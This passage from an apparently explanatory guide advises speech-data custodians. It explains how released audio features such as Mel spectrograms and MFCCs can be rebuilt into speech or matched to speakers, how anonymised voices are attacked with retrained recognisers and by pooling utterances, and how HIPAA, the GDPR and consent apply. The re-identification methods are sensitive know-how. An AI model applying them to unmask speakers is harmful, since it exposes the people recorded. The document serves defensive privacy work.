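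The open questionnaire answers include participants' ratings of each other, and people who were in the room can tell who gave each rating despite the seat codes. Someone could learn that a colleague had given them a low trust score. Each participant also wrote up to three ideas for a company social event, which coworkers might recognise.

A custodian preparing a similar release could make these changes:

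| Open field | Safer form | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 30, 30–39, 40 and over | Precise correction for age, which affects pupil size and heart rate |
| Handedness, education, English proficiency | Controlled access | Open checks on whether language skills affected questionnaire answers |
| Session date | Random session number, with time of day kept | Almost nothing |
| Transcripts | Controlled access, with tables of turn lengths and overlaps left open | Open research on wording |
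| Ratings of other participants | Controlled access, with group averages left open | Open research on trust between individuals |
| Written ideas | Broad themes | Open research on originality |

With these age bands, each combination of sex and age would probably include five to eight of the 40 participants. That protects them from someone who knows only that they took part. It gives much less protection from a colleague who knows which session they attended, because sex and age band will often single out one person in a group of four. Researchers need the group codes to study group behaviour, so if colleagues are a serious concern, all the demographic fields should move to controlled access instead. People with only open access could then no longer check whether a model works equally well for women and men. Moving only the sex field would help little, because the average pitch in the open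 feature tables usually reveals a speaker's sex.

Most of these changes would leave GroupAffect-4's benchmark tasks intact, since the models use sensor data, audio measurements and personality scores, not dates or the words people said. The exception is the benchmark that predicts trust, which needs the individual ratings. For GroupAffect-4 itself, the changes would come late, because others may already have copied the files and the session dates would remain in the published paper.

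## Releasing features or altered voices in place of recordings

If the original audio is too risky to share widely, a custodian can instead release derived features, such as pitch curves or spectrograms, or audio in which software has replaced each speaker's voice. Neither is safe by default, because some features retain nearly everything in the recording, and some altered voices protect speakers only from attackers who don't know the voices were altered.

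### What Bridge2AI-Voice releases

*Bridge2AI-Voice* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026) documents version 4.0.0 of a dataset for finding signs of disease in the voice. The release contains features computed from 48,226 recordings of 1,370 adults from five sites in the United States and Canada, and researchers apply separately for the audio itself. Most participants have a voice, neurological, mood or respiratory disorder. For the recordings, participants held vowel sounds, read set texts and answered open questions.

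| Feature | What it records | Released for free speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | Energy at 201 frequencies, 50 times a second | No |
| Mel spectrogram | Energy in 60 frequency bands, 50 times a second | No |
| Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) | The Mel spectrogram in another mathematical form | No |
| Phonetic posteriorgram | Probability of each of 39 speech sounds, 100 times a second | No |
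| Articulatory traces | Estimated positions of the tongue, lips and jaw, 50 times a second | No |
| Pitch and loudness curves | Values 50 or 100 times a second | Yes |
| Summary measures | Averages and similar figures for a whole recording | Yes |

The team leaves out speaker embeddings because they are highly identifying. It also deletes every second time frame from the spectrograms, Mel spectrograms and MFCCs to make speakers harder to identify.

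The last column of the table reflects a separate concern, that people who speak freely can mention their families, doctors or employers. The team therefore holds back every feature that captures the words of free speech until it has reviewed the recordings. This concern matters much less for set texts, because everyone reads the same words.

The team adopted this policy only after the first releases. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 included free-speech spectrograms, and version 2.0 removed them along with the free-speech MFCCs. Those first versions covered about 300 people, according to the running totals in the release notes. Researchers may still have copies of the old files, and the documentation says that each participant keeps the same code in every version. This helps researchers update their analyses, but it also lets anyone with an old free-speech spectrogram link it to that participant's diagnoses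 and questionnaires in version 4.0. A custodian should decide how to handle free speech before the first release.

### Turning features back into speech

A spectrogram shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. It omits the phase, which is where each sound wave is in its cycle, but software called a vocoder can fill in plausible values and produce listenable speech.

Chae and Son (2026) were designing an office sensor to detect people by sound without recording conversations, so in *From Sound to Occupancy* they tested how much speech could be recovered from several kinds of audio features. They recovered 94% of the spoken words from Mel spectrograms with 64 bands, close to the 60 used in Bridge2AI-Voice.

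Speech rebuilt from released features can also identify the speaker. In *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (2023), software identified the right speaker for 99.25% of 400 samples rebuilt from Mel spectrograms. In *The Impact of Speech Anonymization on Pathology and Its Limits*, Tayebi Arasteh, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2024) converted recordings of German patients to Mel spectrograms and back, changing nothing else. For adults with speech or voice disorders, the equal error rate (EER) rose from about 2% to between 7% and 11%, so the rebuilt speech was still easy to match to the speaker. For children with a cleft lip or palate, it rose from 7% to 23%. The vocoder used to rebuild the audio was trained on healthy English speakers, and one trained on similar patients would probably preserve more of the voice.

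An attacker can identify a speaker from a Mel spectrogram without using a vocoder to reconstruct the audio. Speaker recognition networks such as ECAPA-TDNN first turn audio into Mel-type features, so an attacker can train one on 60-band Mel spectrograms, feed it the released file and compute the embedding that the custodian withheld. Withholding embeddings therefore protects little where the Mel spectrogram is available. It matters for recordings of free speech, because Bridge2AI-Voice releases neither embeddings nor Mel spectrograms for them.

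MFCCs have a better reputation for privacy than they deserve. To compute them, software takes the logarithms $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_M$ of the energies in $M$ bands and applies a discrete cosine transform:

$$c_k = a_k \sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell_m \cos\!\left[\frac{\pi k}{M}\left(m-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right], \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

where $a_0 = \sqrt{1/M}$ and every other $a_k = \sqrt{2/M}$. With two bands, this gives $c_0 = (\ell_1+\ell_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $c_1 = (\ell_1-\ell_2)/\sqrt{2}$. If the bands hold 4 and 2, the coefficients are 4.24 and 1.41, and anyone can solve for the original 4 and 2. If the custodian releases only $c_0$, a recipient learns that the bands average 3 but can't tell them apart.

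The privacy of MFCCs thus depends on how many coefficients the custodian drops. *MFCCGAN* (2023) compares keeping 40 coefficients from 128 bands to saving a photograph at 30% JPEG quality. Bridge2AI-Voice keeps 60 coefficients from 60 bands, which loses almost nothing, so its MFCC file should be about as revealing as its Mel spectrograms. In the experiment with 400 samples, software identified only 16% of the speakers when speech was rebuilt from MFCCs. That figure shouldn't reassure a custodian who releases the full set of coefficients, or one whose attacker compares MFCCs directly without rebuilding the speech.

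Phonetic posteriorgrams and articulatory traces reveal the words more directly. A posteriorgram is close to a timed phonetic transcript, and one entry in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* used posteriorgrams to make a synthetic voice repeat what someone had said. Articulatory traces can serve the same purpose. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US standards agency NIST, tested a system that regenerates speech from such traces with an invented speaker vector. The system uses SPARC, the same method Bridge2AI-Voice uses to compute its traces. These features reveal less about the voice, but pronunciation still narrows the search for the speaker, as Bäckström and colleagues found for the mix of speech sounds in 30 seconds of talk.

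Pitch was much less identifying in their tests, but they counted only how often each pitch occurred. They expect the rises and falls in pitch over time to reveal much more, and Bridge2AI-Voice releases the whole pitch curve.

Crude measurements can also be enough to approximate a recording's spectrogram if they are released for every frame. *Listening to features* (2015) describes a method that searches a small library of other sounds for the ten frames with measurements most similar to each original frame, then averages their spectra. With a library of under seven minutes of audio, a handful of measurements, such as loudness and the balance of high and low frequencies, produced a spectrogram very similar to the original. The method needs a value for every frame, so it can't work from a single average for a whole recording. This makes summary measures the safest features to release, though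 they can still narrow a search for the speaker. Average pitch, for example, is a clue to the speaker's sex.

### Whether dropping frames helps

Deleting every second frame probably does not help much, though Bensoussan and colleagues report no test of it. Each frame covers 25 milliseconds and the remaining frames start 20 milliseconds apart, so they still overlap by five milliseconds. No moment of sound is missing altogether, although sound near the edge of a frame usually counts for less. A speaker recognition network averages over all the frames, and averaging over half of them will give nearly the same result. Losing some of the overlap probably makes it somewhat harder to rebuild clean audio, but an attacker can estimate each missing frame from its neighbours, or train a network on speech with the same frames missing.

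Pohlhausen, Nespoli and Bitzer (2024), in *Long-Term Conversation Analysis*, tested much coarser features, intended for recording people's conversations over several days without storing the words or the speakers' identities. They smoothed the spectrum over time and kept only every tenth, twentieth or thirtieth frame. This made the words harder to recognise, and background noise made them harder still, especially after heavy processing. But in echoing rooms, software that works out who spoke when was significantly less accurate with the version that kept every twentieth frame.

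Even one set of numbers per second can be enough to identify a speaker. Chae and Son trained a small network to summarise each second of sound in 32 numbers, for detecting human noises such as coughs and typing. From these numbers, an attacker could recover at most 1% of the words but could still identify which of 40 speakers was talking in 69% to 77% of the utterances, compared with 2.5% by guessing. They then tried three changes: training the network to hide the speaker, cutting the summary to eight numbers, and sending only the probability of each type of sound. Identification fell to between 38% and 55%.

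Low time resolution hides words because words depend on rapid changes in sound. A voice's character stays fairly constant over time, so a custodian can't remove it by releasing fewer frames per second.

### How software replaces a voice

Voice anonymisation aims to hide the speaker's identity while keeping the words. Most systems first split the recording into parts. In the oldest baseline in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, one network encodes the speech sounds, a second program tracks the pitch, and a third produces a speaker vector much like an embedding. The software then finds the 200 voices in its library that least resemble the original, picks 100 of them at random, and replaces the speaker's vector with the average of theirs. A final network generates speech from the new vector and the original sounds and pitch.

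The parts don't separate completely, so the description of the speech sounds still carries traces of the speaker, such as an accent. Some systems reduce these traces by replacing each description with the nearest entry from a fixed list, a technique called vector quantisation. Others pass on only a phonetic transcription. The most drastic approach transcribes the recording into ordinary text and has a synthetic voice read it aloud.

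A simpler method, based on the McAdams coefficient, needs no trained network. It shifts the resonances of the throat and mouth, which changes the voice's timbre. The software expresses each resonance as an angle $\varphi$ between 0 and $\pi$ and raises that angle to a power $\alpha$. For audio sampled 16,000 times a second, an angle of 1 corresponds to about 2,500 hertz. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a resonance at 500 hertz rises to about 690, and one at 3,500 falls to about 3,280. Systems usually draw $\alpha$ at random so that an attacker can't simply reverse the shift.

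Most of the recent tests give every utterance a new voice. If each speaker had one fixed replacement voice, an attacker could learn to recognise it. But if a release still stores one close-talk channel per person, the channels show which utterances came from the same person, even when the voice changes between utterances.

### Attackers who know the method

An ignorant attacker doesn't realise that the voices are altered and uses ordinary software to compare them with unaltered recordings. A semi-informed attacker also has the anonymisation software. They alter their own recordings of named people in the same way, so that these sound like the released speech, and retrain a speaker recognition network on altered speech. They know everything about the alteration except which replacement voice the custodian's software picked for each utterance.

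A custodian should test against the semi-informed attacker. Researchers need to know how the voices were altered, so the documentation will normally name the method, and several of the tools are free to download. An error rate for the ignorant attacker mostly measures how unfamiliar the altered voices are to the speaker-recognition software.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues show how much the choice matters. They altered their patients' speech with the McAdams method and measured the EER twice, once with software trained on ordinary speech and once with software that had also learned from altered speech:

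| Disorder | Unaltered speech | Altered, ordinary software | Altered, retrained software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria (poor muscle control) | 1.8% | 36.6% | 7.1% |
| Dysglossia (changes to the tongue, mouth or jaw) | 1.8% | 34.3% | 8.7% |
| Dysphonia (disordered vocal folds) | 2.2% | 38.9% | 10.5% |
| Cleft lip and palate | 7.0% | 32.2% | 12.0% |

The retrained software had learned from English audiobooks, so an attacker wouldn't need recordings of patients, or even of German.

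The researchers still judge the method sufficient for large releases. They calculate that at an EER of about 33%, someone searching all 2,742 speakers would face about 900 wrong candidates. This argument assumes the attacker uses the ordinary software. For the 78 people with dysphonia, the researchers count 30 wrong candidates, which they concede someone could check by hand. At the retrained software's error rate, there would be only eight. An attacker would also start with the closest voice instead of treating all the candidates alike.

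### How well current systems hold up

The VoicePrivacy Challenge has compared anonymisation systems since 2020. In 2024, 13 teams submitted 36 systems, and the organisers tested them with a semi-informed attacker. Software also transcribed the altered speech and tried to recognise four emotions in it, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. These are some of the strongest results:

| Method | EER | Words wrong | Emotions recognised |
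|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Voice conversion with blended voices | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Neural codec | 40.4% | 3.2% | 61% |
| Random mix of re-reading and voice conversion | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Transcribing and re-reading | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |

When speech was transcribed and the transcript read aloud again, the attacker could do little better than guess. The neural codec, a network that compresses speech into a short code and rebuilds it, seems to offer the best balance. But its team broke a rule about altering the attacker's training data, which may have weakened the attack and inflated the result.

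The organisers then invited others to build better attackers. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven systems, including the codec and the random mix. The best attackers lowered the EERs by 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative cut of 25% to 44%. For all but one of the systems, the winning team took a network already trained on ordinary speech and adapted it to the altered voices, a routine technique. Tomashenko and colleagues conclude that the earlier results overestimated the protection, but they still call it moderate for the best systems, which had EERs above 25%.

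Seo and colleagues tested five systems built to disguise live speech. They used telephone recordings of 223 people and two speaker recognition programs, and checked how often the right speaker appeared among the closest candidates. To see what chance would give, they also shuffled the names:

| System | Right speaker first | Right speaker in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| VOXLET (weakest) | 12.3% | 45.1% |
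| RASP | 3.0% | 24.9% |
| Comparison system | 3.0% | 24.8% |
| SHADOW | 0.9% | 11.4% |
| PHORTRESS (strongest) | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| Shuffled names | 0.5% | 21.5% |

With VOXLET, an attacker could narrow the search to 50 candidates and have the right speaker among them almost half the time. With SHADOW and PHORTRESS, the right speaker was in the top 50 less often than by chance. Both still leaked some information about the speaker's identity, because the right speaker's average rank was about 540, compared with 736 when names were shuffled.

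PHORTRESS is the system that works from articulatory traces, so its result also suggests that those traces carry little information about the voice's timbre. But the two programs were trained only on ordinary speech, and they compared original recordings with altered ones. That makes them ignorant attackers, so even the best row doesn't measure safety against an attacker who retrains on altered speech.

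### Pooling a speaker's utterances

In most of these tests, the attacker has to name the speaker of a single utterance. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* also reports attacks that use several. The researchers altered recordings of 4,949 people with two of the VoicePrivacy baselines and attacked the altered speech with three retrained networks, using one, three or five utterances per person. In each of the 18 combinations, they tried to link every speaker 55 times, in pools of between 21 and 22,024 known people.

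Pooling five utterances made most speakers easy to link, even though each utterance had a different replacement voice. Averaging must have cancelled out the replacements and left what the speaker's utterances had in common.

Only five speakers were easy to link in all 18 combinations, but this is a strict criterion because it includes the weakest attack with a single utterance. A real attacker needs only one combination that works. Another 166 speakers were hard to link in all 18.

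A custodian can't use such a test to sort participants into safe and unsafe. When the researchers changed only the attacking network, on average 39% of the speakers listed as easy in either test were listed as easy in both. The overlap was about 29% when they changed only the anonymisation system, and changing the number of utterances had a similar effect.

For close-talk corpora, the most important result on altered voices is the effect of pooling a speaker's utterances. GroupAffect-4 has about seven minutes of speech from each participant, or roughly 80 five-second utterances, and its files keep each participant's utterances together. The two baselines are not the strongest systems available, and pooling might work less well against better ones. Transcribing the speech and re-reading it in a synthetic voice should resist pooling best, since only the words are kept. The wording can still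 link recordings, though, and researchers would get most of the same value from the transcript alone.

### What altered voices cost researchers

In the VoicePrivacy results, altering voices preserved words much better than emotions. The strongest protection in the table above added about two wrong words per hundred, but it cut emotion recognition from 71% to 31%, not far above guessing. Recognition fell most for sadness, and with several systems the software missed almost all of it. A researcher comparing moods in such a corpus could wrongly conclude that hardly any speakers had been sad.

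Altered speech can sound natural but still be unreliable for research on intonation. One baseline anonymization system multiplies the pitch of each speech sound by a separate random factor between 0.6 and 1.4. If a speaker's pitch rises from 200 to 240 hertz at the end of a question, factors of 1.2 and 0.8 would turn the rise into a fall from 240 to 192. Systems that keep the original pitch avoid this problem but give an attacker more information for identifying the speaker.

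How much altering voices affects disease detection depends on the disorder and the method. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained networks to tell patients from healthy speakers and measured the area under the curve, the probability that a network ranks a random patient as more likely to be ill than a random healthy person. With the McAdams method, the area fell from 97.3% to 94.9% for dysarthria, barely changed for dysphonia and cleft palate, and rose slightly for dysglossia. Their other method, which shifts the pitch and regenerates the speech with a vocoder, lowered it by nearly seven points for dysarthria.

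Altering the voices impaired measurement of a disorder's extent much more than detection, which is an easier task. The researchers also used recordings of 50 Spanish speakers with Parkinson's disease and 50 without. Software used features of their articulation to predict how long each person could sustain a sound. The correlation between predicted and actual durations fell from 0.71 with unaltered speech to 0.42 with randomised McAdams shifts, so the share of variation explained fell from 50% to 18%. With the same shift for everyone, the correlation was 0.57. Random shifts presumably do more damage because they add differences between speakers that are unrelated to the disease, but a fixed shift is easier for an attacker to undo.

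Alteration can also bias comparisons between groups. In dysarthria classification, the area under the curve fell by about one point for women and four for men. Protection can also differ between groups. One system in the VoicePrivacy Challenge had an equal error rate of 34% for women and 20% for men, where a higher rate means better protection, so an average can hide a poorly protected group.

Some losses appear only when someone finds a new use for the data. HoloAssist is a corpus of people doing practical tasks while an instructor talks them through the steps, and its creators disguised the voices by shifting their pitch. For *EgoVoice*, Kim (2026) wanted to train a spoken assistant on the corpus, but the shifted voices sounded too unnatural. Kim kept the background sound and replaced the voices with synthetic ones reading cleaned-up transcripts at the original times. Of 1,673 sessions,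 1,419 made it through this process, but they lost the original hesitations and tone of voice. Keeping the unaltered recordings under restricted access gives later researchers a way to avoid this.

### Choosing what to release

The custodian should release the least revealing material that still answers the research question:

| What researchers need | What to release |
|---|---|
| Average pitch, loudness or speaking time | Summary measures for each recording or task |
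| Changes in pitch or loudness over time | The original curves, restricted unless a matching test shows little risk |
| The words | A checked transcript |
| Audible speech in which the exact voice doesn't matter | Altered audio, if it passes the test below |
| Voice quality, emotion or the severity of a disease | Restricted originals |

Spectrograms, Mel spectrograms, full sets of MFCCs and speaker embeddings belong under the same restrictions as the recordings they came from. Posteriorgrams and articulatory traces of free speech need at least the same protection as a transcript. For research on intonation, a true pitch curve is more useful than an altered recording and reveals less than the original audio.

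The custodian should test altered audio by attacking it as a semi-informed attacker would. This means retraining a current speaker recognition network on altered speech, pooling everything each participant said, and searching for the closest match in a realistic set of known voices. In a set of 500 colleagues, a random guess would be right 0.2% of the time. If the attack does much better than chance for any group of participants, the altered audio needs the same restrictions as the originals, and most researchers would then prefer the originals.

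By this rule, GroupAffect-4 was right to restrict its recordings rather than alter them, because it was made to study emotion and each participant's speech is easy to pool. Its open feature tables also fit the rule if they hold averages for a task rather than values for every frame.

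## What privacy law and research ethics require

Whether a custodian may release a corpus depends on who made the recordings, where they made them and what the speakers agreed to. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs patient information, and the Common Rule governs federally funded research on people. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs almost any information about an identifiable person. None of the three has a rule specifically for speech corpora, and lawyers disagree about how some of their terms apply to a voice.

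### Who HIPAA covers

HIPAA applies to health insurers, clearinghouses that process health transactions, healthcare providers that bill electronically, and firms that handle patient data for any of them. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), identifying details are protected only when they relate to someone's health, care or payment for care. A clinic's list of its patients is therefore protected, even though a phone book listing the same people is not.

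HIPAA covers the Mayo Clinic's speech assessments. It usually doesn't cover a laboratory that records healthy volunteers or a company that records its own staff in meetings, so it probably wouldn't apply to an American version of GroupAffect-4.

A hospital can share identifiable recordings if the patient has authorised it in writing. University of Utah guidance lists alternatives, including a waiver from a review board, a de-identified dataset and a "limited data set".

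### Whether a recording is a voice print

HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify data. Under the safe-harbour method, the custodian removes 18 kinds of identifier. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations) lists them, including names, most places smaller than a state, dates more precise than the year, and "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints". The list also covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members, so an editor has to cut a spouse's name from the audio as well as the transcript. The custodian must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

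The regulation doesn't define "voice print". The University of Arizona (2023) reads the term strictly, as covering any recording of a voice, and tells its researchers to remove all voice recordings before they call data de-identified. On a narrow reading, a voice print is a template that software computes to recognise someone, which would include a speaker embedding but not a recording. Bensoussan and colleagues appear to read the term narrowly, since they report removing biometric identifiers from Bridge2AI-Voice but release spectrograms of participants reading set texts.

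The choice also affects derived features, because HHS rules out derivatives of anything on the list, such as a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number. If a recording is a voice print, its spectrogram is ruled out too. Taken literally, the strict reading would even bar a speaker's average pitch, which goes too far because thousands of other people share that pitch.

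Even if "voice print" is read narrowly enough to exclude recordings, the safe harbour list also includes "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". HHS describes such a characteristic as anything that distinguishes a person and allows identification. A few minutes of clear speech fits that description, so a hospital would be unwise to release recordings or full spectrograms under safe harbour.

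Safe harbour's actual-knowledge condition favours custodians who never test their data over those who do. According to HHS, knowing about published re-identification studies doesn't count as actual knowledge, but being told that the intended recipient has a table or algorithm that can identify the patients does. A custodian who has matched the corpus's own speakers to public recordings knows far more than published studies could reveal, and would struggle to claim ignorance. The other method, expert determination, uses the test results.

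### What an expert has to show

Under expert determination, someone with suitable statistical and scientific experience must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis. HHS does not require the expert to hold a particular degree, and it sets no numerical limit on the risk.

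The guidance suggests examining whether a feature stays the same over time, whether named sources also contain it, and how well it tells people apart. A blood glucose reading changes from day to day and rarely appears next to a name in public, so it poses little risk. A birth date is fixed, and public registers list it. A voice is closer to a birth date on all three counts, although the number of patients with named recordings online will vary between clinics.

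An expert could cite Wiepert and colleagues' results for searches of millions of pairs, but would need other evidence about recipients who live near the clinic and might know its patients.

HIPAA's expert determination test assesses the risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a speaker, so the access tier can affect the legal result. The same recordings might pass if released only to a dozen vetted laboratories but fail if offered for open download, because anyone could then receive them. Experts may take a data use agreement into account, but HHS warns that signing one doesn't replace the required analysis.

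Some experts set an expiry date for their conclusion because technology and public data change, and a short period makes sense for speech. When the period ends, the custodian needs a new assessment before releasing more data, though copies already in circulation don't automatically lose their de-identified status. The expert also has to consider whether recipients could combine a new release with earlier versions, as they can with Bridge2AI-Voice.

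A limited data set can keep more detail, including full dates, towns and postcodes, provided that the recipient uses it for research, public health or healthcare operations and signs a data use agreement. Voice prints must still be removed, so anyone who takes that term to cover recordings will leave them out. Under a narrower reading, this may be the easiest way to share audio, because the rules for limited data sets have no catch-all entry for other unique characteristics and no actual-knowledge condition. A hospital that shares audio this way is relying on its reading of "voice prints", which is undefined, and should get its lawyers' agreement in writing.

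### Coded data under the Common Rule

The Common Rule applies when researchers obtain information about a living person whose identity they can readily ascertain. Under the federal Office for Human Research Protections' *Guidance on Research Involving Coded Private Information or Biological Specimens*, research that uses only coded information can fall outside the rule under limited conditions, typically when an agreement prevents the researchers from getting the list that links codes to names.

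Withholding the list that links codes to names works for questionnaire answers, but a researcher with a recording may not need the list to identify the speaker. The Common Rule treats private information as identifiable if the researcher can "readily" ascertain whose it is. A review board could take "readily" to mean what a researcher would learn in the ordinary course of the work, which would leave most coded speech outside the rule, or to include anything that free software makes easy. The rule tells federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years and to consider new technologies when they do, so an exemption granted for one speech project may not hold for the next.

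### When a coded recording is personal data in Europe

The GDPR covers information about anyone who is identifiable, directly or indirectly. A custodian deciding whether a person is identifiable considers all the means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify them. Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation* quotes the relevant factors, which include cost, time, the available technology and how it is developing. Matching a voice costs very little when the software is free and there is a public interview to compare against.

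On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. Data protection authorities had for years treated it as though it were. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 of them to the auditing firm Deloitte, which never received the list linking codes to names. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would see their comments.

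The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, sided with them. EDPS (2025) argued in court that the comments remained personal data because the SRB could still identify the people who wrote them, whether or not Deloitte could. The Court disagreed on that point. It held that pseudonymisation may, depending on the circumstances, prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, in which case the data are not personal for that recipient (CJEU, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025). The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data and depends on whether that organisation can identify them.

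Lawyers and campaigners have drawn different conclusions. Burton, in *Rethinking Personal Data*, calls the concept of personal data relative and concludes that the GDPR doesn't apply to a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The digital rights network EDRi argues in *When data relate to us* (2025) that pseudonymised data are still personal data and that identifiability depends on what anyone could reasonably do, a position that is hard to reconcile with the Court's own summary.

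The dispute matters less for recordings than it seems to. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, points out that the Court's condition was that the safeguards must actually stop the recipient from identifying people, including by "cross-checking with other factors". Deloitte had coded text and nothing obvious to compare it with, but a laboratory that receives close-talk audio can compare it with podcasts online. Coded speech will therefore usually be personal data for its recipients, even on Burton's reading. The ruling helps more with summary tables, such as average loudness for each task, if the custodian has removed the ages and dates that would narrow the search.

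In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the Court accepted that a means of identification isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it. A signed ban on speaker identification may not have the same effect, because a contract binds only the people who sign it. Stalla-Bourdillon notes that the Court did not consider outsiders who get hold of the data without permission. She recommends the "motivated intruder" test from the UK regulator's guidance, which starts from what a determined person could do. Under that test, a ban on identification would be one safeguard among several.

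While the project team keeps the list linking codes to names, the coded recordings are personal data for that team. Deleting the list doesn't make the recordings anonymous if someone could still identify the speakers by comparing their voices with public recordings.

The ruling also affects what counts as information about a person. Opinions always relate to whoever holds them. Burton cites an earlier case, *Nowak*, in which an examiner's comments were personal data about both the examiner and the candidate. By the same logic, a GroupAffect-4 participant's rating of a colleague's dominance relates to both of them, and either could have rights over it.

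On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding the relative approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal for an organisation that lacks reasonable means of identifying anyone, even if a later recipient has them. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the new definition. Custodians shouldn't rely on the proposal unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

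### When a voice becomes biometric data

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely. Data are biometric if they result from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural traits and allow unique identification. A recording stored on a server doesn't meet that definition, but an embedding computed from it probably does.

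The extra protection for special category data also depends on purpose. Embeddings computed to find out who is speaking are clearly within the category. If the same embeddings are computed to detect sadness, the extra protection doesn't apply on the literal wording. A cautious lawyer would apply it anyway, because the file is identical and anyone who obtained it could use it to identify the speakers.

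A careful custodian runs matching tests before release. These tests process voices in order to identify people, so the custodian should describe them in the consent form and the ethics application. The custodian also needs a legal basis for using voices from outside the corpus. Leschanowsky and colleagues point out that the creators of VoxCeleb never obtained consent from the celebrities whose voices it contains. The VoxCeleb website now relies on a research exemption in the UK version of the GDPR, and they question whether that exemption ought to cover speaker recognition.

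Speech can also fall into a special category because it contains information about health, religious beliefs or political opinions. Most clinical corpora contain health information, and religion and politics were both suggested topics in the Switchboard calls. A custodian can't rule this out from a dataset's column headings, because the sensitive information may be in what people chose to say.

### Recipients in other countries

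A European custodian who sends personal data abroad needs a legal mechanism for the transfer, often standard contract terms that the Commission has approved. Readings of *EDPS v SRB* also differ on whether this applies to coded data. Burton expects the sender to need the terms even if the recipient can't identify anyone, since the data remain personal for the sender. Stalla-Bourdillon argues that no restricted transfer takes place if the data are anonymous on arrival. With recordings, it is safer to use the terms.

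The United States restricts some transfers for reasons of national security. A Justice Department rule, in force since 8 April 2025, named six countries of concern: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It prohibited or restricted certain transactions that give them, or people and companies linked to them, access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. The thresholds, counted over 12 months, were:

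| Kind of data | Rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |

Replacing names with codes doesn't take data outside the rule. Its definition of biometric identifiers includes "voice prints and patterns", but then refers to enrolment in a biometric system. This may mean that ordinary recordings don't count until somebody enrols them, or the phrase about enrolment may qualify only the last items on the list. A corpus with 40 speakers is far below the threshold under either reading, but one the size of Bridge2AI-Voice, with 1,370 participants in the United States and Canada, could exceed it.

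The rule is aimed at sales, licences and similar commercial deals, and it exempts work under federal grants. A university that shares recordings free of charge may therefore be unaffected, but a company that licenses a corpus should check whether the rule applies. Licensing to a buyer in any other foreign country requires a contract term that bars the buyer from passing the data on to a country of concern.

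Separately, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access data repositories since 4 April 2025. The ban has no minimum number of participants, so it can affect even a small speech corpus if the custodian deposits it in one of those repositories.

### What consent should cover

A lawful release can still surprise the people whose voices it contains. Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues (2026), in *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, reviewed 65 papers and found calls for consent forms to state what types of data a project will share, with whom, how and why. They also found that researchers struggle to explain at the time of consent how a leaked voice recording might harm someone years later, because they don't know themselves, a problem that better wording can't fully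 solve.

Leschanowsky and colleagues ask whether the people in Switchboard and Mixer would still agree to take part if they understood what voice-cloning software can do. They raise a similar doubt about research on fake voices, which often uses existing collections whose speakers may have had another purpose in mind. The Common Rule now requires a consent form to state whether researchers might remove identifiers and reuse the data without asking again. A speaker who is told that identifiers might be removed could reasonably take this as a promise that their voice will no longer be recognisable.

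A better consent form would say that software can match the recording to other recordings of the same person, and that someone with a copy could imitate the voice. It would name the kinds of recipient, including companies if they can apply for access. It should also ask for permission to share the audio in a separate question from the questionnaires and sensor data, so that a person can join the study without agreeing to have the recording shared outside the research team.

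Consent must also be freely given. European regulators doubt that employees can always refuse their employer, which is a concern for any project that recruits through staff networks, as GroupAffect-4 did. It would help to have someone other than a manager do the recruiting and to avoid telling the employer who declined.

Malo and colleagues report that asking every bystander within range of a worn microphone for consent is impractical and may force patients to reveal why they are wearing a recorder. The custodian can delete the bystanders' speech or restrict the recorder to places where everyone has agreed to be recorded.

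### What withdrawal can undo

Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful. A custodian may refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research, though most projects would do better to honour the request where they can.

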